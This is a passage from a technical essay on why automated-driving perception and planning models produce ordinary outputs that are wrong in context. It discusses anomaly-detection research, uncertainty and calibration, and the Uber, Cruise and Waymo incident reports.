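*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) tests a newer method on the same kinds of simulated scene. The method compares small patches of the camera image with patches from normal drives. At a false-alarm rate of 33%, it caught 57% of strange objects, such as robots on the road, but only 4% of stop signs printed on billboards. The second figure is below chance, possibly because the stricter criterion for a hit requires the flagged region to overlap the anomaly's true location, while any flagged region in a normal frame counts as a false alarm. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that the method mainly responds to visual novelty, and billboards also appear in the normal scenes.

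A novelty score did somewhat better in a separate robot-arm test by Elhafsi and colleagues. It flagged 51% of scenes with a misleading object, such as a spatula with a square purple head among purple blocks, and 24% of scenes with an unrelated extra object. So the overlap is not inevitable and has to be measured for each kind of scene.

### Familiar parts, rare combination

A good objection is that a stop sign on an advertisement is simply out of distribution, and a better novelty score would detect it. Stop signs and advertisements are each common in their marginal distributions (their frequencies taken alone), but the combination is rare in the joint distribution. Elhafsi and colleagues themselves classify such scenes as out-of-distribution inputs at the level of the whole system, even though each observation in them is in distribution.

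The objection is correct in some cases. If the camera shows the whole advertisement, the monitor represents the relation between sign and board, and that relation hardly ever occurs in normal driving, then the score can separate the two groups and the proof above no longer applies. Elhafsi and colleagues gave a language model a written list of the objects in view, with phrases such as "on a billboard", and it recognised 15 of the 16 printed signs. They had chosen the vocabulary themselves, so the monitor had the relation from the start.

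A monitor that scores the parts of a scene separately cannot take account of how they relate. A stop sign next to a billboard and a stop sign pictured on a billboard involve the same two objects, and a monitor that compares image patches finds a close match for most of the patches in both scenes. A check of the operational design domain can have the same problem. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides such a domain into a taxonomy, which lists parameters and their permitted ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain one another. In one of its examples, a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. A check of the ranges alone might accept a speed of 130 km/h together with a radius of six metres, a turn that would need about 22 times the acceleration of gravity. Christensen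 and colleagues note that some existing ways of describing a domain cannot express constraints on combinations, and that many of these relations are almost impossible to define in advance.

A monitor that uses a model's internal features can miss the relation too, because training does not require the model to keep information irrelevant to its task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

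Li and colleagues also estimated the best detection that the features could allow by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, an advantage a real monitor lacks. On a hard set of images, this classifier still fell more than five percentage points short of perfect separation with the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it somewhat. Even when the features contain the right information, a general distance measure can obscure it by including irrelevant differences. Using only the relevant features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others.

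Rarity is also a poor guide to danger, because almost every scene is a rare combination of attributes. If 20 attributes describe a scene, each with four equally likely values, there are about a trillion possible combinations. A million recorded scenes cover fewer than one in a million of them, so a monitor that flagged every new combination would flag nearly every scene.

Li and colleagues express this point with Bayes' rule. A monitor needs the probability that an input is out of distribution, which is proportional to $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, but a model of normal inputs supplies only $p(x)$. In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in both directions, which gives an AUROC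 of about 0.86. A wrong model whose mean lies far below 0 flags only the high values, and its AUROC is about 0.92. It does better because its error happens to favor the side where the unfamiliar inputs lie, and nobody would know that side beforehand.

The objection is weaker still if the training set includes a thousand advertisements labeled "stop sign", because the combination is no longer new but the output is still wrong. Unless someone also corrects the labels, collecting more driving data makes such scenes more familiar to a novelty monitor without fixing the output.

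Finally, a monitor cannot use joint rarity when its input does not show the context. If a real sign and a printed one produce the same cropped image, every score computed from that image is the same for both, so the monitor needs another source, such as a map or a wider view. The objection holds when a suitable monitor can see the whole advertisement, but fails when the monitor ignores how the sign relates to its surroundings, when the training data already contain that combination, or when the input does not show it.

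### Ordinary out-of-distribution inputs

Many AI triggering conditions are out-of-distribution inputs, such as the unfamiliar animal in UL's example, or heavy glare if the developers collected too few images of it. A novelty score, more data and retraining are all sensible measures for these inputs.

Some real scenes contain both an unfamiliar object and a misleading combination of familiar ones. Elhafsi and colleagues reconstructed a case in which a truck carried inactive traffic lights, and SCOD flagged 63% of these scenes and 3% of other frames from the same drives. But the simulated truck was often a Tesla Cybertruck, which the perception software frequently failed to recognise, so SCOD may have detected the unfamiliar vehicle rather than the misleading combination. Ronecker and colleagues found that their patch method sometimes flagged only the Cybertruck and ignored the lights. These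 methods might have missed the same load on a more familiar truck.

Conversely, an unfamiliar input can produce an ordinary output. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has features that separate cats from dogs. They tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, scores based on the model's confidence also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. These cases also meet the definition, because the model gives a high probability to an inadmissible output. The class therefore includes unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. All cases in the class pass a confidence check, and some also pass a novelty check.

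### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

A model can produce such outputs even when its confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. A model that gave every sign in the million scenes a 0.999 probability of being real would be perfectly calibrated, because 999,000 of them are real, but it would be wrong about all 1,000 advertisements. Calibration is an average over all inputs with the same confidence, so a model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about every input in a small group. Developers could check calibration separately for advertisements, but they would first have to know which scenes contain one.

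Calibration also depends on what counts as correct. If printed signs are labeled as stop signs, a probability of 1.0 is perfectly calibrated against those labels. Elhafsi and colleagues similarly say that even a perception model with perfect uncertainty estimates could report the signs on billboards without treating them as out of distribution.

Researchers commonly split a model's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a sign too blurred to read. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, which leaves several settings of the parameters plausible. Li and colleagues give the standard formula, in which $\theta$ stands for the parameters:

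$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(Y;\theta)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average uncertainty of the individual models. The second is the epistemic part, which measures how much the models' predictions differ.

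Two models choose between "stop sign" and "no stop sign". If one gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.97 and the other gives it 0.03, each prediction is fairly certain, with an entropy of 0.13. Their average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, so the epistemic part is 0.56, a clear warning. If both give 0.97, the epistemic part is zero and the total is 0.13. Models trained on the same incomplete labels will tend to agree in this way about an advertisement, so their uncertainty will look the same as for a real sign.

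Aleatoric uncertainty can reveal missing context if the labels are correct and the context varies a lot. If half of the things that looked like a given sign were only pictures of it, a well-trained model would give each a 0.5 probability of being a real sign, and the system would have good reason to be careful. But neither answer would then be probable, so this would no longer be a case of an ordinary output that is wrong for its context. If only one in a thousand were a picture, the entropy would be about 0.008 nats, which would give the system little reason to be careful.

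Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, and with unlimited data it would vanish even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a range of plausible parameters, and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew. High uncertainty does not reliably indicate an unfamiliar input either. Models were much less certain about ordinary ImageNet photographs that showed several objects, and confidence scores separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

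Rueß and Burton also describe "ontological" uncertainty, which arises when designers have neglected conditions that the system will encounter. An advertisement that the developers overlooked is an example, and the model's probabilities need not reflect the omission. ISO/PAS 8800 has separate clauses on deriving requirements to manage uncertainty (9.5.2) and on restricting output insufficiencies (9.5.4). This separation makes sense for such cases, because an output can be insufficient even when the model's uncertainty is low.

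### Specification or performance?

The advertisement can expose either of ISO 21448's two kinds of functional insufficiency. If the specification requires the detector to find stop signs but doesn't mention pictures of them, a detector that reports the pictured sign is meeting its specification, and the insufficiency is in the specification. The detector has a performance insufficiency if it was required to ignore pictures and reports the sign anyway.

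In Hawkins's requirements, the detector's limit on false stop signs would rule out reporting the advertisement's sign, but the model's list of test conditions, which Hawkins calls simplified, omits what a sign is attached to. A model could keep its score in every listed condition and still report the sign printed in the advertisement.

Rueß and Burton separate problems caused by the difficulty of the task from problems caused by a particular AI technique. A better technique removes only the second kind. In Elhafsi and colleagues' simulations, the car had a learned detector and a hand-written, rule-based planner that obeyed every sign the detector reported. A more accurate detector would not have helped, because the existing one was already recognising the signs.

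Once developers know about printed signs, they can add them to the specification and train the model to recognise them as a separate class. This may work well for printed signs but may not carry over to the next misleading context. Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The model then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

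## Which scenes cause this in perception?

A scene can mislead a perception model if it weakens the signal, contains something the model has not learned, or contains something that looks familiar but has a different meaning in that scene.

| What goes wrong | Scenes | Does it belong to the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensing: the data carry too little information | Rain, fog, glare, long distance | Only if the model still gives an answer the system acts on |
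| Unfamiliar object: no learned category fits | Overturned car, snowplough, animal missing from the training data | Only if the model confidently gives it a familiar label or reports nothing |
| Familiar appearance, another meaning | Picture of a person or sign, reflection, traffic lights on a lorry | Usually |

Whether a case belongs to this class depends on the model's output, which must be ordinary for the model but wrong for the context. In fog, a detector might give a real pedestrian a score of 0.3, which the system discards. This is dangerous, but it falls outside the class because the low score reflects the model's uncertainty. If the fog hides the pedestrian completely, the image looks like an empty road. Detecting nothing is ordinary for such an image, but it is wrong here, so this case belongs to the class.

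Familiar appearances can mislead perception. A life-size picture of a cyclist on the back of a van looks like a person who is not there. A reflection in a shop window shows a real car in the wrong place. Traffic lights carried on a lorry are real, and the detector reports their position correctly, but they do not control a junction. A depth measurement could reveal that the picture is flat, but it would not help with the lights on the lorry. A map of junctions might help with those, though it could also lead the car to ignore temporary lights at roadworks.

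The trigger can be hard to identify even after a failure. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a detector may miss an object because of its surroundings, or because of the scene's overall appearance, in a way that is hard to describe.

### From one wrong frame to a collision

ISO 21448's causal chain has a single inadequate output at each element. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) replaces each single output with a sequence of errors over time, because one wrong frame is often harmless. A hazardous error pattern describes a set of such sequences, for example all those in which the detector misses an obstacle for more than a certain total time.

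In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to stop five metres short, and can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. Whenever perception loses the stopped vehicle, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² until it is back at its original speed. Suppose the loss begins once the car has slowed to speed $v$ and lasts $\tau$ seconds. The vehicle is then $v^2/2 + 5$ metres ahead. The car covers $v\tau + \tau^2/2$ metres before it sees the vehicle again, and needs $(v+\tau)^2/16$ metres more to stop. It just touches the vehicle when

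$$v\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{2} + \frac{(v+\tau)^2}{16} = \frac{v^2}{2} + 5$$

The smallest $\tau$ that solves this is 1.97 seconds, which matches Czarnecki and Kuwajima's figure. It occurs when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about eight metres away. A loss at the start of braking is far less dangerous, because the car could continue at 15 m/s for almost seven seconds and still stop in time. A normal approach has 150 frames at ten frames a second, and missing fewer than 19 of them cannot cause a collision, however they are spread. If braking is lost for more than about 3.6 seconds, the collision could fall into the highest severity class.

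Real systems also have a tracker, software that follows objects from frame to frame and keeps each object on record for a short time after its last detection. Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested their method on a complete driving system in a simulator by deleting consecutive detections at the worst moment. Their model, with parameters set to match that system, predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. In the simulator, 23 missed frames caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused a collision in every run. The prediction was cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate at its maximum rate during the gap.

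A useful requirement for this detector would therefore limit the probability of 24 or more misses within the 56 frames of the approach. An average miss rate per frame, like the one in Hawkins's stop-sign requirement, would not rule out one long gap in detection.

### False detections

A false detection endangers whoever is behind, as in ISO's road-sign example. Its duration matters here too, as a similar calculation shows. Suppose two cars travel at 15 m/s, 15 metres apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² for a false obstacle, and the driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds later, braking equally hard for the same length of time. The gap shrinks by the speed the front car loses multiplied by the 1.5-second delay. Half a second of false braking therefore shortens the gap by six metres, and 1.25 seconds closes it completely.

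Waiting for several detections removes many brief errors but not a picture that stays in view, and it delays braking for real obstacles. Rejecting uncertain detections also discards some real objects along with the false ones.

### Does a threshold still work in rain?

Developers usually choose a rejection threshold using recorded data. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) examines whether a threshold that meets its target under one condition still meets it under another. The paper studies car detection with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

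The detector combined four PointPillars neural networks trained from different random starting points. At least three had to find a car before the system counted a detection. The two uncertainty measures were a spatial indicator, which rose when the networks disagreed about the car's position and size, and an existence indicator, which rose when their average confidence fell. The system rejected every detection whose uncertainty exceeded the threshold.

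The data came from two public collections, each with its own trained detector:

- KITTI: 3,769 frames from 45 drives, with 27,175 car detections.
- nuScenes: 6,019 frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, with 40,036 car detections.

Patel and Jung took thresholds set under one condition and applied them to another. They did this between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the KITTI and nuScenes datasets, in both directions each time. They split near from far at the median detection distance, about 35 metres in KITTI and 21 metres in nuScenes. The weather comparison used 4,449 clear and 968 rainy daylight frames from nuScenes. The dataset comparison changed the sensor, the place and the detector at once, so it served only as a control.

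The target limited the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, calculated for each frame and averaged over all frames. A statistical procedure called Learn then Test chose the threshold so that this share stayed below the limit $\alpha$ with 95% confidence. That guarantee holds only for data like those used to choose the threshold. For the new condition, the applicability test therefore computed a 95% confidence interval from $L$ to $U$ for the same share:

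- If $U \le \alpha$, the target is applicable: the data show that the threshold still meets it.
- If $L > \alpha$, the target is not applicable: the data show that the threshold fails.
- Otherwise, the result is not determined.

Patel and Jung fixed limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, plus looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. They repeated the analysis on five random splits of the data. There was too little data to select any threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%, which left 240 outcomes at the other three limits.

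Counted by frame, 168 of the 240 outcomes were definite, meaning either applicable or not applicable. At the 1% limit, the spatial threshold failed on all five divisions when moved from nuScenes to KITTI, and on one when moved from near to far on KITTI. The existence threshold failed on three when moved from far to near on nuScenes. No threshold failed at 1% when moved between clear weather and rain. At 10%, thresholds moved from near to far or from clear weather to rain failed on at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the two indicators, while those moved the opposite way passed on all five.

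Counted by recorded sequence, no threshold was shown to fail. Only five of the 240 outcomes were definite, all of them passes at the 10% limit on nuScenes. Patel and Jung regard this as the valid count, because annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position. Treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Even without a single wrong detection, showing that a limit is met takes at least

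$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta'}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent sequences, where $\delta'$ is the permitted probability of error. At the 1% limit, this means 299 sequences to select a threshold and another 368 to test it, for each condition. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes in all, of which 24 are rainy daylight scenes. The failures counted by frame are a good reason to collect more data, but they do not establish how often thresholds fail in rain.

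When wrong detections were counted by frame, the thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a threshold can meet the target by rejecting almost everything. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target on missed objects.

They also looked at what changed when thresholds failed. AUROC here is the probability that a wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a correct one.

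| Move (indicator) | Wrong share of all detections | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI (spatial) | 34% → 76% | 0.915 → 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes (spatial) | 19% → 51% | 0.729 → 0.655 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes (existence) | 33% → 42% | 0.844 → 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI (spatial) | 35% → 55% | 0.749 → 0.905 |

In rain, the uncertainty measure separated correct from wrong detections about as well as before. But there were more wrong detections, and they were spread differently across the frames. As a result, with a threshold chosen to meet the 10% limit, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. A developer who checked only AUROC would have missed this increase. The rainy scenes also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the cause.

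Long distance and rain degrade sensing, yet many of the wrong detections had low enough uncertainty to pass, so these could belong to the class. However, "wrong" here includes loosely fitting boxes around real cars and boxes around unannotated objects, some of which may have been cars.

### Can a model describe the danger?

*DriveSOTIF* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that process both images and text can learn to explain what might go wrong in a difficult driving scene, as people often can. The dataset has 1,114 images from an existing collection of such scenes, each with a caption and five questions. Some questions, such as how many vehicles are visible, have short answers. Others ask for the risk, its cause or a recommended action.

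Commercial language models wrote the captions, questions and answers, and another, GPT-4.1, checked them. People then reviewed 595 samples and found errors in 3–4% of them. The researchers further trained eight open models on 90% of the data and tested them on the rest.

All eight models improved on the short-answer questions, from 54–59% correct before fine-tuning to 60–65% after. The advertised 11.8% gain is one model's relative improvement, from 58.0% to 64.8%. GPT-4.1 scored answers to the open questions from 1 to 5. The smallest model improved from 3.84 to 4.30, but the largest InternVL3 model fell from 4.79 to 4.62. GPT-4.1 had also checked the reference answers, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with its own judgement.

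The images mostly show bad weather, difficult light, and objects that look or behave unusually. The results therefore provide little evidence about pictures, reflections or traffic lights on lorries. Many questions are also worded as if a risk exists, so the scores do not measure how often a model would raise a false alarm in a harmless scene.

Huang and colleagues also tried their models on four real scenes from outside the dataset. For a night scene with glaring headlights and a wet road, the model's output included reduced visibility and a recommendation to slow down. In another scene, a child was hiding in a flattened cardboard box on the road, with only part of a foot visible. The human driver stopped in time. The model's output included the boxes, a bicycle and the cluttered street, but not the child.

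The cardboard box has a familiar appearance but a different meaning in this scene. Flattened boxes on a road are usually rubbish, so a detector that reported only a box would be producing an ordinary output. The general warning about clutter was reasonable but did not include a specific reason to stop. The fastest model also took 0.59 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card and 2.16 seconds on a computer designed for vehicles and robots. A car at 15 m/s travels about 9 metres in 0.59 seconds and 32 metres in 2.16 seconds.

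### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, found that the automated driving system had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

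According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane generally had the goal of following that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
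|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

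The label kept changing, but for about four seconds every prediction placed her outside the car's path. In STEAM's terms, this was a long sequence of errors in the one output that mattered for braking. Predicting that a bicycle will follow its lane is ordinary, but it was wrong here because she was pushing the bicycle across the road. Tempe is not a pure example of the class, because the changing labels were a sign of trouble that a steady detection of a printed stop sign would not give. The NTSB's timeline also contains no probabilities to compare with a threshold.

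The NTSB does not use SOTIF terms, but its findings fall fairly clearly into two SOTIF categories. The failure to recognise a person with a bicycle was a performance insufficiency. The lack of any provision for jaywalking was an insufficiency of specification, because the system did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The choice to discard an object's past positions whenever its label changed was also an insufficiency of specification.

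These weaknesses made each other worse. Because the software did not assign a jaywalker the goal of crossing, it could predict the person's path only from observed movement, and only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian. The labels were too unstable for that. Stable labels alone would not have been enough, because whenever the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software predicted travel along the left lane. It needed either the correct label for long enough or a prediction method that depended less on the label.

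The triggering condition was foreseeable. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered this. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known types of limitations.

Uber's precautions against false detections then delayed the response. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

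The human operator was supposed to be the main safeguard, but had been streaming a television show and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

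After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. It then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version. According to Uber's account in the NTSB report, the system would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new version contained other changes too, so it is unclear from this test how much of the improvement came from better recognition and how much from the corrected path prediction.

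## How does it arise in planning and in end-to-end driving models?

A picture of a stop sign is never a reason to stop, so a detector's response to one has a fixed right answer, but whether a manoeuvre is right depends on the situation. Pulling over, giving way and overtaking are all routine, and each can help in one place and injure someone in another.

Planners also tend to receive less context than detectors. A camera image of a school bus may show flashing lights and children, but a conventional planner works from a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. If the list doesn't include the lights, the planner cannot respond to them.

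### A planner based on optimisation

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a path by solving an optimisation problem many times a second. In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach (2024) applied ISO 21448 to a generic MPC planner for German motorways. The planner's ordinary outputs are the paths it usually computes for inputs of a given kind, though it has no learned output distribution.

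Every 50 milliseconds, the planner predicts the car's motion over the next six seconds, in $N = 120$ steps, and looks for the steering and motor commands with the lowest total cost:

$$\min\ \ \ell_s + \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left(\ell_e + \ell_o + \ell_u\right)$$

The term $\ell_s$ rewards progress along the road. The others penalise distance from the lane centre ($\ell_e$), closeness to obstacles ($\ell_o$) and strong or abrupt control ($\ell_u$). Constraints also require the solution to avoid collisions, maintain tyre grip, obey traffic rules, be reasonably comfortable, and end in a state from which the car can remain safe, such as a standstill.

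Conrad and Schildbach assumed that the map, the object list and the predictions reaching the planner are reliable. Any insufficiency they found therefore belongs to the planner or its specification. They worked through several of the methods that ISO 21448 suggests, such as examining the operational design domain, the architecture and the algorithm, and arrived at 14 functional insufficiencies and 40 numbered triggering conditions. These are some of them:

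| Triggering condition | What the planner does | What is wrong with it | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | Stays in the middle of its lane | Ambulances and police need a clear path between the lanes | A "rescue alley" driving mode |
| Vehicle close behind | Brakes suddenly for something ahead | The vehicle behind may hit the car | Penalise hard braking and take account of the gap behind |
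| Faster car cuts in | Brakes to restore the gap | The gap is already growing | Relax the minimum gap for faster vehicles |
| Stationary obstacle just beyond the six-second horizon | Keeps its speed | The car may be unable to stop in time | Lower the maximum speed |
| Merging lanes with unclear right of way | Waits | The car may never get in | Predict how other drivers will react to the car |

The horizon problem can arise when two permitted conditions, high speed and low friction, occur together. To stop within the horizon, a car that can brake at $a$ must travel no faster than $v_{\max} = 6a$, with $a$ in m/s² and $v_{\max}$ in m/s. The original domain allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and a friction coefficient as low as 0.15, roughly that of ice. At that friction the car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s², so the highest safe speed is 32 km/h. From 130 km/h it would need about 25 seconds to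 stop. Conrad and Schildbach therefore tie the maximum speed to the available braking, raise the minimum friction, and raise the lowest permitted temperature from −20 °C to +4 °C.

The largest change is a backup planner. It runs constantly on a separate computer, uses a more accurate tyre model, and drops the comfort and traffic-rule constraints. It takes over when the main planner finds no acceptable path, for instance because cargo has fallen onto the road. The switch depends on a flag that the main planner's solver returns with each result. A flag of 1 means the solver found an optimal path, 2 that it found a usable path but not an optimal one, 3 that no path satisfies the constraints, and 4 that the solver failed to find one.

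The backup doesn't help in the traffic jam, because staying in the middle of the lane satisfies every constraint. The solver returns a 1 while the car blocks the ambulance. Like a detector's confidence score, the flag measures how well the solver did on the problem it was given, which didn't include an ambulance.

For such cases, Conrad and Schildbach propose seven special driving modes in addition to normal driving, including one for wrong-way drivers and one for oversized vehicles. The rest of the vehicle, not the planner, has to recognise the situation and request the mode, which they list as a requirement for whoever integrates the planner. This division is reasonable, but it leaves the hard part, recognising the context, to a component they do not design.

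The paper reports no measured effect for these changes and leaves an extensive simulation study to future work, so it is not yet known how much they help. Many of the triggering conditions are also unconfirmed, which in ISO's terms makes them potential triggering conditions. Conrad and Schildbach say that simulations still have to confirm the ones they derived from extreme parameter values, and that several conditions taken from the literature may affect some other part of the system.

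### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car was designed to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision and to stay where it was after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software classified the impact as a lateral collision and commanded the car to pull over. That ordinary manoeuvre was wrong in this context because a person was low on the ground in the car's path.

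The cause was mainly faulty perception. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the incident and found, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, that the system failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Pulling over would have been sensible if the car really had been struck from the side with nobody near it.

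The specification was arguably also at fault. Pulling over at the wrong moment can kill someone, which is far worse than blocking a lane by staying put unnecessarily. A rule requiring the car to stay still until it had located everyone involved in the collision would have kept it from moving despite all three perception errors, provided the car noticed it had lost track of the woman.

Cruise's recall report does not separate these explanations. It locates the defect in the "Collision Detection Subsystem", which handled both sensing and planning, since it detected the collision and chose the response. Cruise's remedy was to update that subsystem, and the company says the car would have remained stationary with the update.

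The combination was also very rare. The recalled software dated back to October 2021. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out whether and when the problem could recur. It said the review took that long partly because the circumstances were rare. The recall covered 950 driving systems.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

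Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a feature that kept its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, could produce the wrong action. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move it out of the way. Moving out of the way is ordinary and usually appropriate, but it was not permitted while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was extended.

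The feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the system sometimes classified itself as obstructing a vehicle when it should have waited.

Nothing in the recall report suggests that the cars failed to see the buses. The immediate cause was prediction, which some engineers count as part of perception and others as part of planning. But after the remedy, as Waymo describes it, the software no longer ranks clearing the road above staying still for a bus with active signals. That suggests the deeper cause was the specification. A school bus is both a vehicle to keep clear of and a vehicle to stop for, so the two rules were bound to conflict, and the earlier prediction method had apparently kept that conflict from mattering.

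Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October and installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the Austin school district wrote in a letter that a Waymo had passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In an email to Waymo on 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) noted that the district had documented 19 incidents and had asked the company to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined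 to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An unoccupied Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to its remote assistance service. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

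This failure has a different cause from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly, and it is routine for it to set off again after a human confirms that the way is clear. But the human's answer was wrong, and the design allowed the car to proceed on that answer alone, even though the lights and arms were active in clear daylight. A rule ranking priorities would not have prevented this, because the system was acting on the information that there was no signal to obey.

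In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. According to NHTSA's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the school bus incidents the agency identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

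The fix may have made the incidents less frequent, even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If the incidents were spread over those periods, the monthly rate after the fix could have been as little as a fifth of the earlier rate and still have produced a majority. But the fix did not end the behaviour. The January incident suggests that cars continued to pass stopped school buses partly because the behaviour has more than one cause and the recall describes only one. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

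### From camera images to a path

In the Cruise and Waymo cases, the companies could name the part of the software that went wrong. This is harder with vision-language-action (VLA) models, because a single trained model takes in camera images and outputs a path for the car. It usually also outputs a sentence explaining the path, such as that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

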